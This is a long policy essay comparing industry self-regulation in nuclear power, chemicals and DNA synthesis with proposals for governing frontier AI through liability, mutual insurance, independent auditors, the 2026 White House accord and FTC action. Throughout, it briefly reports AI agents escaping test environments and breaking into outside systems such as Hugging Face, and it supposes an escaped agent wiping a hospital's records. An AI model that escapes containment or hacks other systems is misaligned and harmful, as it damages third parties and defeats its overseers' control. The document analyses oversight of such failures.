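In Camacho (2026), *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh says that today's high levels of safety "are possible because of what INPO does", and that INPO's inspections are far more intrusive than the NRC's. Nieh is an expert who sees both kinds of inspection, but he has also cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify cutting his agency's inspections, so he has a reason to rate INPO highly.

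Economists cannot check his claim the way they checked Responsible Care, because every utility joined INPO at about the same time, leaving no comparable American plants outside it. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger make this point about such programmes in general. A comparison of plants before and after 1979 could not separate INPO's effect from those of the NRC's tighter rules, better equipment and the owners' fear of another accident. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), credits the good record to operators, industry bodies and the regulator.

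In 2002, after INPO and the NRC had both been inspecting American plants for more than twenty years, a worker at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a large rust hole in the top of the reactor vessel. A former NRC commissioner called it the closest brush with disaster since Three Mile Island. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody can separate its contribution from the regulator's.

INPO's secrecy may encourage managers to speak more openly, since nobody outside the industry will read the report, but it can also keep safety warnings from the public. Gunter (2019), an anti-nuclear campaigner, cites a 1991 investigation by congressional auditors, who found that the NRC had drafted public warnings about reactor problems and then withdrawn them because INPO had already alerted the industry privately.

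In 2026 the US government began to change the arrangement. The NRC approved a 38% cut in the hours it spends each year directly inspecting plants, according to Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), and Morgan Lewis reports a 50% cut in resources for security inspections. The new system took effect on 1 July, according to an NRC memorandum. Staff are to assess the combined effect of this and other changes by December 2028, then review the NRC's agreement with INPO. New companies are also entering the industry and may not share its habits. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belongs to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

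If safety holds up while the regulator withdraws, INPO will deserve more of the credit than sceptics allow. But serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would prove little. An industry body strict enough to keep out reckless firms can also keep out responsible newcomers. Devanney, a blogger who favours cheaper nuclear power, complains that the big utilities control INPO and do not want new competitors.

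### DNA synthesis: the customer who goes elsewhere

Companies that make DNA to order can use the same machines to produce a harmless gene or part of a dangerous virus. In 2009 several large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agree to compare every order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms, to check who the customer is, and to have a specialist review anything suspicious. The consortium has said its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity.

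Screening takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper, because specialists' time does not get cheaper with it. Suppose checks and expert reviews cost a supplier an average of $20 per order. That is 2% of a $1,000 order, but 20% if better machines bring the price down to $100. A supplier outside the consortium can skip the checks, charge less and deliver sooner. The lack of checks makes it attractive to dishonest customers, and honest ones have no particular reason to avoid it.

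This makes the industry's overall protection much weaker than its average member's. If nine of ten suppliers stop 95% of dangerous orders and the tenth stops none, a buyer who picks one at random will succeed about 15% of the time, and a buyer who knows which one to pick will always succeed. In nuclear power, by contrast, any plant that becomes safer reduces the overall danger, whatever the others do.

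Tests suggest that membership alone does not guarantee that suppliers will catch dangerous orders. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped it fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. This suggests that few of them treated the order as a reason to refuse, though they might not all have supplied a terrorist, since American companies may lawfully sell such fragments to legitimate researchers. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that screening software missed many versions of dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The team ran this test on computers and made none of the proteins.

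Governments have been slow to get the remaining suppliers to screen their orders. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. This steered customers to those suppliers, but did not stop a private buyer with bad intentions from going elsewhere. In May 2025 President Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. At the end of 2025 none of the three required every supplier to screen its orders.

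### The three side by side

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | DNA synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms in the 1990s | All 26 US operators in about 2010 | Most of the capacity, but not all suppliers |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited | Strong |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong, since one accident could close every plant | Likely, but no disaster has tested it |
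| Inspection | None at first, then audits of management systems | Every two years, with grades | No equivalent of INPO's visits |
| Main sanction | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Loss of membership |
| State backing | Pollution laws separate from the programme | A regulator that can close plants | Mostly guidance and conditions on public money |

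Nuclear power has the strongest entry in almost every row, so it is hard to tell which feature matters most. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people who understand the industry but have no stake in protecting it. The first two columns fit that conclusion. But certification failed to improve Responsible Care, which suggests that outsiders also have to measure the right thing.

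Offshore drilling helps separate the state's role from the companies' own. The oil spill commission found that from 2004 to 2009, workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European ones, even though many of the same companies drilled in both. Differences in the work may account for some of this, but the gap is hard to blame on the companies' character. The American oil industry relied on its main lobbying group, the American Petroleum Institute, to write its safety standards. An industry representative told the commission that these had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could already meet. European regulators required each company to show that it had a complete system for managing safety.

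### How well AI fits

AI companies' safety frameworks most resemble early Responsible Care. Each company chooses its own thresholds and largely reports on its own progress, and no association can penalise it for falling short. The White House accord of September 2026 added external auditors, much as the chemical association did in 2005. If those auditors confirm only that a company has internal controls and follows them, the chemical record gives little reason to expect safer models. The auditors would also need to examine results, such as how often outsiders get past a model's filters.

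The accident studies also suggest that AI companies are likely to work hardest to prevent conspicuous failures that can be traced to them. A model that breaks out of a test environment exposes its developer to embarrassment and lawsuits, and OpenAI reacted strongly when this happened. Companies are likely to do less about harm that is thinly spread or can't be traced to a particular model, because it is more like routine emissions.

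Those who want an INPO for AI can point to some real similarities between the two industries. Only about a dozen AI companies have a safety framework, fewer than the 26 utilities whose chief executives met in one room. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage the whole industry's reputation, and proposes a mutual insurer for its largest risks. He works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. AI companies could afford a body like INPO, whose 2010 budget of $99 million equals about 13 hours of Anthropic's revenue at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026.

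Competition is a much bigger difficulty. When one utility had an accident, its neighbours only stood to lose, because they could not win its customers. An AI company's rivals can gain from its failures. Anthropic released a new model while OpenAI was dealing with its security failures, and break-ins by Anthropic's own models did not put investors off its shares. AI companies are not yet as vulnerable to each other's accidents as the utilities were. A catastrophe might change that, as Three Mile Island did before the utilities set up INPO, but the first AI disaster could be far worse.

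INPO's methods would also need to change for AI. A company that releases a model every three months would release eight between inspections. Two-thirds of an INPO team came from other companies, and a Google engineer who spent two weeks inside OpenAI would almost certainly learn valuable secrets. OpenAI's dismissal of its three safety researchers shows how seriously companies take leaks. Permanent inspectors who never work for a rival would reduce the problem, but they would know less about the newest methods. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* raised similar objections to copying INPO for offshore drilling, and added that cooperation among oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less serious for regulated utilities. AI companies face the same concerns, as OpenAI's question to Congress about a joint pause showed.

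Industry self-regulation also depends on the threat of government action. US officials have used export controls to hold back AI models, but no agency licenses a frontier AI company or can close it for a poor safety grade. Without such an agency, a chief executive whose company received a grade of 4 could explain it to other chief executives and then change nothing. Even with a regulator in place, managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant resisted change for years.

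Foreign developers and published weights make AI less like nuclear power and more like DNA synthesis. American utilities' customers could not switch to electricity from a less careful operator in China. A person whom Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse to help with a cyberattack can try a model from a developer outside any industry safety group, or download one and remove its refusals. Protection against this kind of misuse depends on the least careful developer with a capable enough model, so a group of careful companies can only delay the attacker until a less careful developer has one. The delay may still be valuable, because defenders can use it to fix the flaws the attacker would exploit.

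Accidents inside a developer's own laboratory follow the nuclear pattern instead. If OpenAI monitors its training runs better, its own models are less likely to break out, whatever other developers do. An inspection club could therefore make its members safer even if foreign rivals stayed outside, as long as those rivals did not gain so much on the members that they quit the club.

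## Liability and insurance

A bad inspection grade mattered to a nuclear utility partly because it raised the company's insurance bill. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm to others, can give companies in any industry a financial reason to reduce danger, whether or not they care about safety or belong to an industry association.

Courts use two main rules to decide whether a company must pay for harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. If an AI agent escapes during a test and wipes a hospital's records, a hospital suing for negligence has to show that the developer should have used a better barrier, and the developer can reply that its barrier was as good as anyone's. Under strict liability, the hospital only has to prove that the agent caused the loss. Because the developer then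 also pays for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented, it has a reason to run fewer dangerous tests as well as to make its tests safer.

### Full liability in the two-firm game

In the game between two firms, a fast firm has a 10% chance of causing the public a loss of 400. If the firm has to pay for that harm, its expected costs rise by 0.1 × 400 = 40. At V = 100, being fast gains a firm only 16 before liability, so both firms are careful. At V = 300 the gain is 56, which is more than the expected liability, so both are fast again. The gain equals the expected liability at V = 220.

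Liability alone does not keep firms careful in the larger market, because it charges a firm for the harm it causes but not for the market share it takes from its rival. At V = 300, the fast firm gains 60 from that share and its rival loses the same amount, so the public bears the extra danger and gets nothing in return. Liability still helps because it cuts the net gain from being fast to 16, which is low enough that managers who value a clear conscience at 20 stay careful.

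Negligence liability may deter firms less when a whole industry is racing, because no company looks careless compared with its peers. If a fast firm has only a 30% chance of losing in court, its expected payment is 12, which is too little to deter it even at V = 100.

These figures assume that the firm can pay. A firm with assets of only 150 expects to lose 0.1 × 150 = 15, which is less than 16, so at V = 100 it will be fast even if every victim sues and wins. Damages would deter it only if it had more than 160 to lose.

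Courts could get round this by awarding larger damages for near misses, which a firm can afford to pay. If being fast also brought a 20% chance of a minor break-out, for which a court would award 100, the firm's expected payment would rise from 15 to 35. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil favours larger punitive damages for this reason, while other scholars would limit or ban them to make liability easier to insure.

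### What an insurer can add

Trout's December 2025 paper on insurance examines when cover makes companies more or less careful. A company that has passed its losses to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard. The insurer can respond by charging riskier customers more, making customers pay the first part of any loss, inspecting them, or attaching safety conditions to the cover. It can also exclude some risks, reject claims from customers who broke the conditions, or refuse to insure a company. Insurance reduces harm only if these measures prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes.

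The table below applies four insurance arrangements to the firm that can pay only 150.

| Arrangement | What being fast adds to the firm's expected costs | Deters at V = 100? | Deters at V = 300? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary cover, priced accurately | 15, because the firm declines the cover | No | No |
| Compulsory cover, same premium for everyone | 0 | No | No |
| Compulsory cover, priced accurately | 40 | Yes | No |
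| Compulsory cover, which insurers refuse to fast firms | Everything it would have earned | Yes | Yes |

A firm that expects to lose 15 will not pay 40 for insurance, so Trout thinks a judgment-proof firm will buy it only if the law requires it. The flat premium is worse than no insurance because it removes even the firm's incentive to avoid the expected loss of 15. An accurate premium restores the incentives of full liability, but it cannot stop a race that full liability would not stop. Trout makes the same point about first-mover advantages and concludes that insurers can help only by doing more than setting accurate premiums.

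Refusing cover is a much stronger restraint, but only if someone requires the firm to be insured. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of tankers carrying Iranian oil, which could not unload without insurance, so their owners would not take new cargoes. As far as I know, no American law requires a frontier AI company to carry catastrophe cover before it trains or releases a model. If one did, a company that could not get cover could not legally go ahead.

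Insurers may also pay for safety work that no single company would fund. American car insurers support an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout uses house fires to explain why. A homeowner has little reason to pay for the protection that a fire-resistant house gives the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole neighbourhood gains from every fire that does not spread. Much AI safety research presents the same problem, because rivals can use the results. However, Trout says insurers seldom cooperate to fund such work.

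Trout expects insurance to add little where a product harms the company's own customers or where losses are small and frequent, because markets and ordinary liability already discourage such harm. He thinks it is most promising for rare disasters that hurt third parties, such as a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes. He published this example seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Insurance does much less about deliberate attacks, since an attacker cannot buy cover for them, so he thinks police will still be needed.

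He also finds little evidence that the largest AI developers are judgment-proof, but he considers only losses that commercial insurers might cover, up to about $20 billion for one company. In June 2026, Anthropic held enough cash and short-term investments to pay that six times over. But Trout and Koyejo's report puts the direct health-related losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. A company worth $1 trillion could pay at most a tenth of that, and a $20 billion policy would add another 0.2%. For disasters on this scale, an insurer could make a difference mainly through the precautions it demands, since its payout would cover so little of the loss.

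### Nuclear liability and its cap

The main American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 law on nuclear accidents. According to Trout and colleagues, traditional insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry collectively covers about $13 billion more, and the government covers the rest. The government's part is less definite, because the Act caps the industry's liability at the first two layers and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. If an accident caused $100 billion in damage, insurers and reactor owners would pay less than 14% of it.

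A liability cap has the same effect on incentives as a lack of assets. In the two-firm game, a rich firm whose liability is capped at 150 expects to pay 15 for being fast, the same as a poor firm with only 150 in assets. Defenders of the cap usually argue that without one, nobody would have insured or built reactors. Trout and colleagues credit the Act with giving private insurers the confidence to enter the market while keeping utilities accountable. But a separate regulator also licensed and inspected the plants, so their safety did not depend on the liability rules alone.

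The shared second layer gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant. The government's layer gave owners less reason to be careful because, as Trout notes, the Act set essentially flat rates. Congress later phased out the government's promise to cover owners' losses, and the industry took on more of the risk. Supporters of a backstop for AI would need to avoid flat pricing.

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes something like the second layer for AI. If a company caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier companies would pay the rest. According to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the trigger could be something other than inability to pay.

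Suppose the firm with 150 is fast and its careful rival has to cover the other 250. The fast firm still expects to pay only 15, while the rival now expects to pay 25 for a danger it did not create. Victims are better off, and the rival has a strong reason to watch the fast firm. But the scheme prevents accidents only if the rival can also act on what it sees, and companies seldom have power over a competitor's laboratory.

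### A mutual insurer for frontier AI companies

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Dattani, Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist propose a mutual insurer for frontier AI companies. They argue that courts are slow and poorly equipped to handle cases involving frontier AI, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, with no expert investigation of what went wrong. The mutual would put the companies' own money at risk, enforce standards, organise peer reviews of incidents and pool safety research.

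In the fuller design that Trout and colleagues sketched in July, the mutual would make no profit, and its members would pay first, in effect insuring each other against catastrophe. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers (which insure other insurers) would contribute expertise but only a minor part of the money. Investors could take on some of the risk above that, and the government could cover losses too large for everyone else.

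If five members of the mutual shared the loss of 400 equally, each would pay 80. A firm deciding whether to be fast would then expect to bear only 8 of the harm it might cause, compared with 40 if it paid the full loss alone, or 15 if it paid alone but had only 150 to pay with. Equal sharing would therefore make the race worse. To avoid this, the mutual would have to charge riskier members more or be able to restrain them.

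As a condition of cover, a mutual insurer could, for example, require its members to admit inspectors, report every break-out within a day and monitor all internal training runs. A member that broke the rules could face a higher premium, a rejected claim or expulsion. Expulsion would be a serious penalty if investors, cloud suppliers or the law required cover, but otherwise it might have little effect.

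Companies have some reasons to join a shared insurer. They can't buy enough cover elsewhere, and a disaster at one company could damage them all, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear utilities. Members would also each spend less on research by sharing it. But the December paper concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to form by default. Trout therefore wants a law requiring companies to have cover for catastrophes, and would bar them from meeting that requirement with a pure captive, an insurer owned by the one company it covers.

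*Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, a post on an effective altruism forum, argues that frontier AI companies make poor insurance customers because they are large enough to do mostly without outside insurance and know far more about their own risks than an insurer does. This difference in knowledge could ruin a voluntary mutual insurer, since companies that knew they were safer than their premiums implied would stay out, while those that knew they were more dangerous would join, much as heavy polluters joined Responsible Care.

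The nuclear industry is also an imperfect precedent, because the utilities' mutual insured its members' own plants, while an AI mutual would mainly pay outsiders. Its members would all want to prevent accidents, but they would also want to resist victims' claims.

### Pricing a catastrophe without a loss history

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) applies traditional tests for whether a risk is insurable. These require, among other things, that losses be accidental, that insurers be able to assess them, that the maximum loss be limited, and that the premium be acceptable to both insurer and insured. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI could fail nearly all of these tests.

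Insurers normally set prices using past claims. The mutual's supporters cite the Philadelphia Contributionship, founded by Benjamin Franklin in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick, as Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* recounts. But Philadelphia had enough house fires for an insurer to learn what made houses safer. There have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, and data on smaller accidents quickly becomes outdated. Trout and colleagues say that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach insurers, while the length of task an AI agent can complete doubles about every four months. At that pace, year-old claims involve agents that could handle tasks only an eighth as long as today's agents can.

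In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) replies that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and could do the same for the most severe AI risks. Trout and colleagues would also use tests of a system's current performance in place of past insurance claims. Such estimates may be badly wrong about the overall chance of disaster, but they could still be useful if they correctly identified which company was safer, because a company's incentive depends on how much its premium falls when it takes more care.

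Correlated losses are a harder problem. An insurer can cover thousands of house fires because they rarely happen at once, but three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one provider's error, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. A mutual with a handful of members would spread the risk even less. A catastrophe might also reduce the value of all AI companies just when the mutual needed their money.

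Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Investors put up the full amount in advance, earn interest, and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes charging each developer a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent safety score. If a safe developer paid 8% a year on a $1 billion bond and a risky one paid 12%, the difference would be $40 million a year, little more than a day's revenue from a model that earns $1 billion a month. The bonds might help to pay victims, but they would have to be very large, or the surcharge very steep, to slow developers down. Someone would still have to assess the developers, so Trout and colleagues do not see bonds as a substitute for standards and audits.

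Trout's two co-authors on the September proposal share his commercial interest, since all three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also has its own audit standard. Kvist thinks AI systems that pass the company's audit could get better insurance terms (Fortune, 2025). A legal duty to insure would probably bring the company more business. Trout says the company did not fund his December paper, in which he openly acknowledges how often insurers fail to reduce harm. The July report has many authors from other organisations, but several of them work for insurers and brokers that would also profit from a larger market.

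### Cover, claims and law in late 2026

Many insurers have been trying to reduce their exposure to AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard wording for American policies, published optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business cover. The insurer Berkley has gone further, with an exclusion for claims from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, quoted in National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. Lawyers writing in National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* expect similar clauses to spread to other policies, including those that protect directors.

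Insurers have not yet generally withdrawn from covering AI. AIG told regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) finds that many AI losses still fall under ordinary policies. Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered by policies that do not mention AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October report from the Wall Street Journal. That month, Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers it would advise clients to avoid any insurer that imposed AI exclusions.

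The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. A hospital that loses its cover may ask its AI supplier for a guarantee, or buy less AI, and either response would put some pressure on developers. But a blanket exclusion applies however carefully a system was built, so it gives developers no reason to take more care.

Insurers offer little cover designed for AI. Hindustan Times reports that Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, a thirtieth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a class action. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo and so has reason to stress the demand, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a reposted news article, reports that OpenAI has discussed setting up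 a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, though OpenAI said at the time that it did not have one. A captive would set money aside for claims, but the company would in effect be inspecting itself.

The claims so far have little in common with the catastrophes that the mutual is meant to cover. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a discount that its chatbot had invented, so the company using the AI paid, not a developer. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. Other plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged suicide and murder. These cases may establish when a developer is liable for its model's output, but they will not settle who pays if an AI agent escapes from a laboratory and damages thousands of businesses.

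Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US law, largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. Moody's Analytics has argued that it may protect AI companies less, because their models help create the content. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defects. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims still have to prove a defect, though courts may presume one in some technically complex cases. Some industry officials, however, want the US government to provide a backstop for AI liability. That would protect victims and insurers, but it could repeat the flat pricing of Price-Anderson.

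Insurance might also help enforce the voluntary White House accord. David Sacks suggested that if staff reported a safety problem under the accord's internal controls, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. An executive who might have to pay personally would have a strong reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to avoid recording it. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that fear of lawsuits already leads companies to suppress the findings of investigations.

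## Outside auditors and binding law

Companies can suppress the findings of their own investigations, so governments and insurers often want an outsider to check. But an outsider hired by the company may also prefer not to report bad news. A large experiment in western India measured how much the hiring arrangement matters.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to pay for a yearly pollution audit. A private auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the reports unreliable. A plant could buy one for $200 to $300, often less than the measurements would have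 cost. The system had these problems despite safeguards that were sensible on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their certificates for filing false reports.

Researchers working with the regulator tested a different auditing arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept hiring their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things.

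1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. They paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

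When plants hired their own auditors, the reports greatly understated pollution. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for dust from boilers, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the reported dust figures fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings.

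The improvement in reporting came from the incentives, not from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and these same firms reported more truthfully at the plants that the researchers had assigned to them.

About six months after the last audits, the plants with assigned auditors were also polluting less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity more than 70% of the time when it found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

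The size of the reduction is uncertain, partly because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for some of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. They tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers who repeated the readings might have started colluding with the auditors.

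If every wrong reading favoured the plant, auditors hired by plants revealed about 35% of violations and assigned auditors about 86%. In the larger market of the two-firm game, where being fast gains a firm 56, a penalty has to exceed 160 to deter the firm from being fast at the 35% detection rate, but only 65 at the 86% rate. Better auditing can therefore make a much smaller fine sufficient.

### Who picks, pays and checks the auditor

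In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hires its auditor directly. A government that wanted to copy their design for AI could charge frontier companies a levy, assign each company an auditor, and have a second team repeat some of the tests unannounced. The assignments would have to last longer than a year, because an auditor needs time to learn how a company trains its models.

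AI safety is harder to measure than dust. Gujarat's auditors and the engineers who checked them used the same equipment and procedures, but two competent teams that try to get past a model's filters may honestly reach different results because one has a better idea or more time. Before paying auditors for accuracy, a government would need standard tests that give similar results when different teams run them.

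Gujarat's plants also had reason to care about an honest report, because it went to a regulator that could cut off their utilities and had done so to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. An equally honest report on an AI company would achieve much less if it went only to the company.

| | Picks the auditor | Pays the auditor | Checks the auditor | Receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
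| Gujarat, usual system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, seldom in practice | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers who repeat 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator |
| White House accord | The AI company | Not stated, but presumably the company | Nobody named | A committee of the company's board |

### The White House accord

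On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. He published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but the agreement is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control.

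1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also ensures that its models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

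If an AI agent escaped containment during training, the first layer should detect the escape and the second should determine why the barrier failed. The outside auditor would then test the repair and report to the committee. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the public or the government what the auditor found.

The auditor's task is also narrow. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides how they are intended to operate. If a company plans to review each alarm within a week, the auditor can truthfully confirm that it does, even though an escaped agent could do damage within an hour. Certification of the chemical industry's programme had the same weakness.

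Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards. The Cato Institute sees the free choice of auditor as an advantage because it avoids a slow government licensing system. The Gujarat results count against that view, since plants there could reward lenient auditors partly because they were free to choose them. AI evaluators may behave better, because there are few of them and a public failure would hurt their reputations. But Duflo and colleagues warn that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

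The accord provides no penalty for a breach. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The Cato Institute praises the accord but complains that nobody knows who will decide whether a company's controls are robust, whether a clean audit protects it from legal action, or which sanctions the government might use. A new developer that never signed would have no duties under it.

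The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that companies intended their 2023 voluntary commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Three years later, the new accord says only that turning its measures into law may make sense as the technology develops.

### Broken promises as deception

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also be breaking the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices. If a company announces that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, some customers will choose its products for that reason. If it has no such auditor, or has one and hides that the controls failed, it has misled those customers. The FTC could then act even though no law required an audit.

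The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the FTC has already acted against companies for failing to protect consumers' data. But the process can be slow, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had deceived users about privacy and agreed to an order requiring outside assessments every two years. It paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

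This kind of enforcement works best when the promises are precise. A court can decide whether a company hired an auditor, but would struggle to decide whether its controls were "robust". Companies that fear the FTC therefore have a reason to promise less. Deception law is also meant to protect consumers, but an escaped agent might wipe the records of a hospital that never bought the company's products. The FTC could instead argue that careless testing is an unfair practice, a claim that does not require a broken promise.

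The FTC began its inquiry in the summer of 2026. A senior official confirmed it the day after the companies signed the accord, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In mid-October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. It wants records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials, which it could check for promises the companies did not keep. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays a report that the agency also plans to question both companies' top executives.

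Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reported on 1 October that the FTC had not said it had found a violation. The White House may not want an aggressive case. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, belongs to the White House's AI task force, which in Engadget's view is more concerned with American leadership than with regulation. However, Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in a cybersecurity test go on to hack someone.

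### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them.

Embedding evaluators permanently would fix a problem that the Gujarat experiment left in place. Plants there knew when their auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution filters or turn down their boilers for the day. An AI company that knew the date of its audit could likewise hold back its riskiest training runs. An embedded evaluator would see ordinary working days and might hear internal warnings that a yearly audit of formal controls could easily miss. Duball relays a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company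 ignored them.

However, evaluators who spend every day with a company's staff may come to share their views. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot remain impartial. More hopefully, they found that the same audit firms became more honest when the terms of their work changed. Embedded evaluators do not yet work on such terms, because the AI company still decides whom to admit and can limit what they publish.

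The arrangements were incomplete in late 2026. METR had assessed the role of AI in Anthropic's research, but the public could not see much of the evidence. In October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its monitors.

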